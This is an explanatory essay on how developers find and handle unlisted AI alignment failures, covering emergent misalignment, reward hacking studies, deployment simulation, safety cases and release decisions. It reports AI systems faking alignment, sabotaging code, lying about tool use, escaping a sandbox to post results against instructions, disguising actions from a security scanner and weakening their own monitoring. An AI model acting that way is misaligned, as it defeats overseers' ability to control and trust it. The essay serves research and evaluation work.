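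Researchers have also partly explained the effect. Evans (2025) suggests in *Emergent Misalignment* that the training encourages malicious behavior in one area and that nothing in it encourages the model to stay aligned elsewhere. Other researchers found patterns of activity inside the models that resemble a "toxic persona", a character the model can play. Training on insecure code strengthens these patterns, which then become active when users ask about other things. Companies' safety training doesn't cause the fault, since Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had never had any.

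The explanations quickly led to remedies. Researchers can greatly reduce the misalignment by suppressing the harmful patterns during training, or by adding a small amount of later training on harmless examples, even from a different subject. In one study, the misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. Emergent misalignment is good evidence that researchers' lists of failures were incomplete and that they had underestimated what was missing. But it is hardly evidence that a superintelligence can't be aligned, because researchers caused the fault by training on bad examples and found ways to reduce it within months.

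### When a model learns to cheat

In the insecure-code experiment, researchers chose the bad examples. A model can also learn bad behavior on its own during reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. One example is reward hacking, where the model gets the reward by cheating, such as by making a program quit in a way that the tests record as a success.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used extra training documents or prompts to tell a model about ways to cheat at programming. They then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic used to train its products. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. To their surprise, it also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious people and reason about harmful goals. When they used it as a coding agent, it attempted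 sabotage, including in the code for their study.

After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Someone who relied on the chat tests would have thought the training had worked.

Three remedies were effective: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third, the model still learned to cheat but no longer became misaligned in other ways. This fits the earlier finding that training a model on insecure code does not cause wider misalignment when the user has asked for such code.

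This result was less surprising than the first. Betley and colleagues had published their preprint nine months earlier, and the Anthropic researchers had tests for misalignment ready. Of two earlier studies of reward hacking, one had found broad misalignment, and the other had found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Researchers therefore knew that this could happen, but not how likely it was. The experiment doesn't show how likely it is in ordinary training, because the researchers had told the model how to cheat.

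### Reducing failures that have names

Researchers can often reduce a failure once they can describe and measure it, and AI systems can now do much of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), reward hacking and making up facts.

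Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The score for each method combined three to five tests of the same failure. On each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

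(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

For example, a model that improved from 40% to 70% closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test, 40% on another and none on the third therefore scored zero. This makes it hard for an agent to succeed while neglecting one test, but a failure that no test measures does not affect the score.

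For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents did not know about. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the failure in longer simulated conversations.

The agents also did better than people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck.

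The study is good evidence against the view that alignment failures are generally intractable, at least in small models. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public tests for them already existed, and contrast them with problems that people find hard to judge, such as eliciting latent knowledge. The study therefore provides little evidence about failures that nobody has listed.

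When the agents in the experiment worked with only one test of a failure, their improvements did not carry over to other tests of the same failure. We have even less reason to assume that reducing ten known failures will reduce an eleventh that nobody has identified. It might, if Yudkowsky is right that a model's good habits are connected, but the experiment didn't test this, because the hidden test for each failure measured the same failure as the other tests.

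A more informative experiment would hide a whole kind of failure from the agents. For example, they could reduce the other nine kinds without knowing about sycophancy, and researchers could then measure how sycophancy had changed. Repeating this for each of the ten would give a rough idea of how far the benefits spread to kinds of failure the agents weren't trying to reduce. But like a search for planted flaws, the experiment would cover only failures that somebody had already thought of.

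## New kinds of failure found in deployed AI systems

Millions of people ask deployed AI systems for things that no tester would think of, and developers can search the records of this use for kinds of failure that are missing from their lists. OpenAI has described several ways of doing this, as well as a case in which its tests missed serious failures.

### Replaying old conversations

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on prompts that somebody wrote or picked because they are difficult. These tests show how the model copes with hard cases, but not how often it will fail in normal use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe another method, deployment simulation, which has five steps:

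1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an AI system search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed, and add any important ones to the list.
4. Have an AI grader count how often each listed kind appears. These rates are the forecast.
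5. After the release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare the two.

Nobody has to guess which requests will cause trouble, because the sample contains whatever users happened to ask.

The method also makes tests harder for a model to distinguish from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from older kinds of test as tests. This weakens the worry that a model behaves well only because it detects a test, although a more capable model might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

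Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For the last three models, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hate speech and false claims to have finished a task. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release, then revised them after the release but before looking at the results.

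### Calculator hacking

Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT releases they studied. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, so a user could think it had looked something up.

They call this calculator hacking and class it as a form of reward hacking. The model had learned to use the search tool without really searching, presumably because its training rewarded any use of the tool, regardless of purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that it also let the model avoid citing sources.

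When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.1's release using older conversations, the automated search found calculator hacking. The older model's replies did not need to contain the behavior, because the new model produced it in response to ordinary requests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says in one place that the method found the problem before release. The research paper makes the more cautious claim that the search would have found it if somebody had run it in time.

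For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. Williams and colleagues assumed that the search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. On those assumptions, they could rule out with 95% confidence any new kind more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. A failure that common would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and very rarely fewer than ten. But the main evidence that the search is this sensitive is that it found calculator hacking, a fairly common failure that the team already knew about.

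### How accurate the forecasts were

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

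The simulation was less successful against the simple forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it came closer than this forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and it was no better on average. The rates of 11 kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer for eight of these. A forecast is most useful for changes this large, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

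| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very accurate. The last was about 21 times too low, so a developer who relied on it would have thought calculator hacking had nearly disappeared when it had tripled.

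Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Changes in what users asked for mattered less. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They regard the differences as an engineering problem they can probably solve. That seems reasonable for chat, but the problem is harder for agents, which edit files and send requests to other computers. Giving an unreleased model real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

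So the team had another AI system imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to coding agents. At first, an AI judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitator the original records, a copy of the code and other information, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

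A more basic limit is that the method can miss rare failures. OpenAI says that the method, as tested, can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. If a product handled 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about ten times a day.

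### AI reviewers and unhappy users

Developers can also look for unlisted failures after a release. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI reviewers look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether the model had done something wrong. The model was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, in these conversations as in others.

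In one conversation, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. The model described a different earthquake and kept insisting that there had been none in the user's area. In another, the model promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A third user made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete some data from a spreadsheet, and the program deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear when the user ran the program and complained, but a reviewer who saw only the code could easily have missed it.

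Nobody told the reviewers which failures to expect, but they found known differences between models, such as GPT-5's less friendly tone compared with GPT-4o. More capable reviewers also did better on a test set labelled by human experts, with GPT-5 ahead of the older o3, and o3 ahead of the still older o1. The ability to find failures may therefore improve along with the systems that cause them.

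In most of Sheahan's examples, the model broke rules that OpenAI had already written, so they are new situations more than new kinds of failure. A search that starts from unhappy users will tend to miss failures that users enjoy, such as flattery, and those that harm someone else. In one case, the model polished a message asking another person for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The reviewers noticed it only because the message itself sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

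Some changes are too mild for anyone to complain about at first. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the habit developed without an obvious change in any test score. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. Its training had accidentally rewarded metaphors about these creatures, and later training spread the habit to other settings, much as emergent misalignment spread from insecure code to other subjects. OpenAI turned off the personality and removed the reward.

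### A model that kept trying

A more serious case involved a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave the model to some of its staff under monitoring. Earlier models usually gave up when a restriction blocked them, but this one often looked for a way around it.

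One task was to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told the model to report its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging app, but under the benchmark's public rules, participants were supposed to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model followed the public rules. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then posted its results. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the idea, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. This leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo it.

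On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what the scanner was checking for and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI's safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

The company's existing tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

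- It wrote new tests based on the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which made it less likely to stray from them.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it until the user has checked what is happening.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. That rating is too low for at least one of them, in which the model issued a command to stop every program it could on one machine. The command did nothing only because it timed out.

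OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July 2026 it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This is encouraging, but the replay used known incidents, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company disclosed two further cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behavior.

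### Estimating what has not happened yet

Suppose a system completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of trials. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same reasoning in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* In their 100,000 sampled conversations, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

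If a system handles a million tasks a day, a bound of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures a day. The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

The rule of three concerns how often a system fails, but a developer may also want to know how often its failures will be of a new kind. Suppose the developer has sorted 200 recorded incidents into kinds, and 12 incidents are each the only one of their kind. Good–Turing estimation puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at 12/200, or 6%.

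To see why, imagine picking one of the 200 incidents at random and comparing it with the other 199. It would look like a new kind of incident only if it was one of the 12, and the chance of that is 6%. If the next incident comes from the same source as the others, its chance of being a new kind should be about the same.

The estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts the incidents. It would be 0% if all the incidents went under one broad heading and 100% if each had its own. It also gives a harmless new failure the same weight as a disastrous one. It is still a better basis for the catch-all than a guess, because it uses the developer's own record of surprises.

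Both estimates assume that future cases will resemble past ones, and a more capable model can make that assumption false. If 2% of the 3,000 tasks gave the system an opportunity to break out of its sandbox, but it was never able to use one, the bound of 0.1% is correct for that system. If a more capable successor uses half of these opportunities, it fails on 1% of the same tasks, which is ten times the bound.

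The Good–Turing estimate can fail in the same way. Suppose 30% of the new model's incidents come from abilities that earlier models lacked, and all of those incidents are of new kinds. If the old estimate of 6% still holds for the other 70%, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.06, or about 34%.

Changes in how people use AI cause similar problems. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the deployment simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The simulation predicted many ordinary failures surprisingly well. But for six kinds of misbehavior that they associate with agents, its errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest, because the old conversations contained little work by agents. Williams and colleagues likewise warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models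 can do.

### Whether small failures give enough warning

Some AI researchers think developers can manage with imperfect tests because small failures will come before large ones. They expect any problem that could lead a powerful system to threaten everyone to do less damage in weaker systems first, and they expect people to notice, find the cause and fix it. If people don't fix it, the harm should grow over time, much as other capabilities have grown, so many bad outcomes would come before an extinction and give people plenty of reason to stop.

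Others expect very capable systems to fail in new ways. A system can't carry out a secret plan until it can make one, and it may have no reason to reveal its aims until the plan can succeed. AI systems' abilities are also uneven. One that makes silly mistakes in conversation might already be far better than any human at something nobody has tested, so developers could underestimate how dangerous it is. Optimists answer that long-term planning will probably be one of the last abilities to develop, and that early attempts at deception will be clumsy enough to notice.

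The pessimists also point out that making failures rarer does not limit how bad they can be. Suppose a system fails 1,000 times a year and each failure has a one in 1,000 chance of being catastrophic. The chance of a catastrophe that year is about 63%. If developers reduce the failures to 100 a year, the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 10%. But if a more capable successor also fails 100 times a year, and each failure has a one in 100 chance of being catastrophic, the chance rises back to about 63%.

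The goblin failure supports the optimists' view, since it was harmless and OpenAI found its cause. The long-running model is harder to classify. OpenAI caught its failures while they were small, as the optimists predict, but earlier tests and models had not prepared OpenAI for them. Whether there had been a warning depends on what the earlier models did. OpenAI writes that they "would simply stop" when they reached such limits, but also that they "did not manage to find vulnerabilities". If the earlier models looked for weaknesses and failed, their records contained a warning before any model got out. If they never looked, this kind of failure appeared only at a higher level of capability, as the pessimists would expect.

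People also disagree about whether OpenAI fixed the cause. Critics say that it mainly got better at catching the model, which still put finishing a task ahead of following its instructions. This is partly unfair, because OpenAI also trained the model to act less often without permission. But OpenAI reported only how many bad actions the safeguards caught in the replay, not whether the model attempted fewer. A monitor that works when a model openly explains its workarounds may not work when a model hides them. Deployment simulation has a similar weakness, because its graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception.

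Small failures are also less useful if only one company learns about them. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for when and how to share misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

The optimists' argument works only if, for every kind of failure that could be catastrophic, a milder version comes first, people notice it, and they find and remove the real cause before they build something much more capable. The pessimists need only one exception, but they can't assume one exists just because nobody can list every kind of failure. A remedy for a small failure, such as training a model to remember its instructions, may also prevent larger ones that nobody has thought of.

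Whenever developers discover a serious new kind of failure, they could search the records of earlier models for milder versions of it. Finding them in 18 of 20 cases would support the optimistic view that serious failures usually follow milder ones, and the other two cases would show what sort of failure arrives without warning. If developers found them in only five, they would have much less reason to count on a warning from the next model.

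## Making decisions when some failures are unknown

A developer who can't count on a warning still has to decide whether to release the next model. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries support similar decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too.

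### How a safety case records doubt

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the main claim is that releasing an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One supporting claim is that if people start using the system for a new type of attack, the company will take it offline within seven days. This depends on three further claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within the next five days, and the company switches the system off within one more day. The evidence for the last claim is a successful drill.

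A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a step in a safety case. It may contradict a claim directly, for instance if such attacks often go unnoticed for months. It may cast doubt on the quality of the evidence, as when nobody kept proper records of the drill. Or it may show that sound evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, the drill may have gone well, but managers who stand to lose money might ignore the protocol in a real emergency.

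Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer builds the argument, then looks for defeaters with the help of outside critics. The developer can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or record it as a residual doubt, in which case somebody must assess and explicitly accept the risk. Until the developer has done one of these, the claim the defeater affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

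The seven-day claim depends on three links between evidence and claims and on four background assumptions, any of which could be wrong. If these seven components are independent, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. A whole safety case has many more components. Being more thorough can also lower the calculated confidence, for example when an engineer splits one vague step into three careful ones. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend such figures mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak steps.

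Some defeaters are harder to handle because nobody can describe them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from published safety arguments into seven categories. One category, uncertainty, includes "ontological" defeaters, a form of the catch-all that covers risks nobody has yet identified. The paper's example is a drone that reliably avoids obstacles unless some unforeseen phenomenon makes it misidentify them.

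Nobody can refute an ontological defeater. Under a strict reading of Assurance 2.0, it would leave every safety case unsupported, even one for a footbridge. The developer therefore has to record it as a residual doubt and estimate its size, which is difficult. Barrett and colleagues explain that developers can't list new types of attack in advance, so they rely on monitoring. But monitoring may miss a new type of attack, and assessing that risk requires knowing how harmful such attacks could be. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause.

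### The review of DeepMind's safety case

An AI schemes when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for the claim that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that its tests showed the model did not have both.

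Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months on an outside review, with little contact with DeepMind. They praised the clarity of the argument and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found a lot missing:

- DeepMind did not define severe harm. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.
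- It was unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and other software around it.
- "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run Search, Android and Gmail.
- DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable sign by which anyone could tell that it had expired. Meanwhile, developers keep improving abilities that help with stealth, such as planning, because they make products more useful.

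The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Two faulty software releases caused severe harm without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost perhaps $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

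Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a counterexample. Both incidents were also accidents, and a rare accident does not show that a saboteur could cause similar damage at will. Still, making one harmful change that looks like an honest mistake takes much less stealth than a long conspiracy. DeepMind also supported its claim only with a brief comparison to human employees.

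The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. One reason is that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters and called them important, but it still expected the safety case to hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted them as residual risks. But DeepMind had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable, so the reviewers couldn't judge how much confidence the case deserved. A manager who reads that a system is safe despite several open doubts can't tell whether the remaining risk is one in a million or one in ten.

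The review judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision, although the reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract the developer's bias towards finding it safe. Their findings are good evidence that the safety case was incomplete, but hardly any evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

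### What engineers know before they trust a system

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how engineers build new devices that have to work the first time. The essay is by a physicist who became an AI safety researcher and whose former colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere.

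Such engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about, and what heat, vibration and radiation it will be exposed to. Their models use each part's tolerances to predict how the whole device will perform, even when parts fail. Their tests produce many measurements to compare with those predictions, which can reveal problems that a pass-or-fail result would hide. If a sensor survives a vibration test but shakes twice as much as the model predicted, the engineers learn that they misunderstand something, even if they don't yet know what.

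The Parker instrument worked on its first flight, although nobody could have tested it inside the solar corona. Superintelligence poses a similar problem, since nobody can safely rehearse the moment when it first has the power to take over. But nobody can write an exact specification for an AI that founds and runs a company like Amazon. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, even he didn't know how to run a cloud computing business, because none existed. Nobody has a model that predicts an AI's behavior in new situations from its parts, either.

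The essay argues against specifying only what an AI must not do, because a capable system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions and nobody knows how to guarantee that it will respect their spirit. This is a good argument against relying on a longer list of prohibitions. But ruling out catastrophe is still a narrower task than specifying everything a good company should do, so minimal alignment may be easier to engineer than full alignment.

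A commenter suggested building a reliable system from many less reliable AIs. If three AIs vote and each is wrong 0.1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.0003% of the time. But if they are copies of one model with the same flaw, the majority may be wrong almost as often as a single copy. The essay also distinguishes reliability in familiar conditions from robustness in new ones. For example, a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may fail in cold rain.

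### Margins, stages and stopping rules

Without that kind of understanding, developers can still prepare for failures they haven't listed, for example by leaving a safety margin. A bridge that can hold 90 tons but carries at most 30 will survive anything that reduces its strength by less than two thirds, whether or not the engineer thought of it. Similarly, a developer whose tests find no trouble in tasks of up to 20 hours might limit the system to five-hour tasks. This helps only if shorter tasks are safer, and a system that is trying to escape may need only one opportunity.

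Releasing a system in stages limits the harm from unknown failures while developers learn from its use. Suppose an unlisted failure would seriously harm one user in 10,000. Releasing the system to ten million people at once would harm about 1,000. Releasing it first to 50,000 would harm about five, and the chance of at least one case occurring would be over 99%. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

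Releasing a system in stages protects people only from failures that show up on a small scale and can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. A system that waits to misbehave until it has enough power would behave well at every early stage.

A stopping rule lists the findings that will halt a release, and is written before anyone has a product launch to protect. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber risks. Anthropic, by contrast, said that its most capable models would not require a pause if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. A stopping rule should also allow for unknown failures. For example, it might require testers to stop whenever they find a serious failure of a kind that wasn't on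 the list, even if somebody has already fixed it, because the list was evidently less complete than they thought.

### One decision with numbers

Suppose a company has a design for a very powerful system. A safe release is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −10,000, and never building the system is worth 0. The company could also build the system and delay its release for testing, which subtracts 10 from the value of the outcome. The tests have a detection power of 80% and never raise a false alarm. If they find a catastrophic flaw, the company abandons the system.

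Let c be the company's credence that releasing the system now would cause a catastrophe. This should include unlisted failures and the chance that the safety argument is unsound. The expected values are:

- Release now: 100(1 − c) − 10,000c = 100 − 10,100c
- Delay for testing: 100(1 − c) − 10,000 × 0.2c − 10 = 90 − 2,100c
- Never build: 0

| Credence in catastrophe | Release now | Delay for testing | Never build |
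|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 87.9 | 0 |
| 1% | −1 | 69 | 0 |
| 10% | −910 | −120 | 0 |

Release is the best choice when the credence that the system is unsafe is below 0.125%, delay is best between 0.125% and about 4.3%, and never building is best above that. A company that is 95% sure the system is safe should therefore not build it.

The second threshold depends heavily on the tests' detection power. If the power is 99%, testing would be worthwhile up to a credence of 45%, but if it is 60%, only up to 2.2%.

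Let q be the company's credence that aligned superintelligence is impossible, even by the minimal standard. Suppose that release would certainly cause a catastrophe if it is impossible, and that this design otherwise has a 1% chance of causing one. The chance of catastrophe is then c = q + 0.01(1 − q), which exceeds 4.3% once q exceeds about 3.3%. The company should therefore make the same choice whether q is 10% or 99.99%. If the design would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if alignment is possible, the company shouldn't build it whatever q is.

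Near-certainty that alignment is impossible matters more when the choice is between delaying superintelligence and never building it. Suppose the company could leave this design unbuilt and pay 5 for further research. If alignment is possible, the research has a 20% chance of producing a safe design worth 100. The net value of the research is 20(1 − q) − 5, where q is the credence that alignment is impossible. This is positive until q reaches 75%. At a credence of 37%, the research is worth 7.6. At 99.99%, it would waste nearly all of the 5, which would be better spent on preventing anyone from building a superintelligence. If a safe design were worth 1,000, the research would be worth paying for until q reached 97.5%.

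These figures leave out the chance that someone mistakes an unsafe design for a safe one. A 0.1% chance that the research leads to such a mistake, and so to a catastrophe, would lower the expected value by 10, more than the 7.6 the research would otherwise add.

The example also assumes that if the company doesn't build the system, nobody else will. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over safeguards, and that OpenAI announced a deal with the department hours later. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival will build a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe. Never building and abandoning the system after the tests find a flaw are then each worth 0.3 × (90 − 1,000), or −273. Testing is now better than never building at any credence below about 16%. But this holds only if the company's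 own release would stop the rival. If the rival would go ahead anyway, its system adds the same danger to all three options, and the threshold returns to 4.3%.

### Whether doubt can veto everything

If the loss from a catastrophe is a million instead of 10,000, the company should not build the system if its credence is above 0.045%. A critic could say that the chance of some unknown failure is always at least that high, so this reasoning would never allow anyone to build anything.

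This objection is fair against a doubter who won't say how large her doubt is or what would reduce it, but much weaker against one who does. If she puts the chance of a catastrophic flaw at 5% and a search with 90% detection power finds nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 0.5%. With the original payoffs, releasing the system would then be better than abandoning it. If she stays at 5% whatever the search finds, she must think the search has no detection power, and she should explain why.

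The decision-maker should also count what the world would lose without the system, including unknown benefits such as cures nobody has thought of. For most products, the worst plausible failure is limited, and past experience justifies assigning a low probability to unknown failures. Neither is true of a superintelligence, so someone can use the same reasoning to reject a superintelligence and approve a footbridge.

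### Rejecting plans that would have worked

Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that, all else equal, researchers should prefer rejecting an alignment plan that would have worked to accepting one that fails. The first mistake only delays the benefits, while the second could cause an existential catastrophe. He also concludes that researchers should choose assumptions that do the least harm if they are wrong.

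That preference may lead people to reject the plan they need. Suppose 5 out of 100 proposals would work. A loose screen passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad, and a strict screen passes 40% of the good ones and 1% of the bad.

| Screen | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | Chance that a passed proposal is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Strict | 2 | 0.95 | 68% |

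The strict screen rejects half of the good proposals that the loose one keeps, and about a third of the proposals it passes are still bad. A sensible compromise is to use the loose screen to decide what to study and a very strict one to decide what to deploy. Worley counts pursuing a research programme that unexpectedly fails as the dangerous kind of mistake, but that mistake becomes a catastrophe only if somebody builds and runs the result.

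Worley's own reasoning shows why "all else equal" matters, since the most cautious assumption is no use if no plan based on it can succeed. He says it is safer to assume that AI systems have no minds, because methods that use only their algorithms and behavior would still work if they had minds. But he thinks those methods are likely to fail, so he recommends the riskier assumption that AI systems do have minds.

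### Research that might prove a pessimist wrong

Belief that alignment is impossible could also stop people from refuting it. If pessimists persuade everyone to stop looking for a solution, nobody will find one, and the lack of a solution will look like confirmation even though it isn't evidence of impossibility when nobody has searched.

Pessimists can avoid this by separating research from deployment. Karl von Wendt, one of the two people who summarised Yampolskiy's paper, argues that alignment research is worthwhile even if alignment is impossible, because it teaches people about the dangers of misaligned AI. Optimists have a similar reason to support attempts at an impossibility proof, since the step where a proof fails may suggest a design that works. But studying alignment by building ever more capable systems runs the risk that worries pessimists, so this argument mostly supports theory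 and experiments on weaker models.

### Whether an impossibility proof would change policy

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines that the answer had been yes. In that case, governments could have secured the world's uranium, watched for enrichment plants and severely punished anyone who built one. The post suggests a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible, because a clear proof would greatly strengthen the case for regulation.

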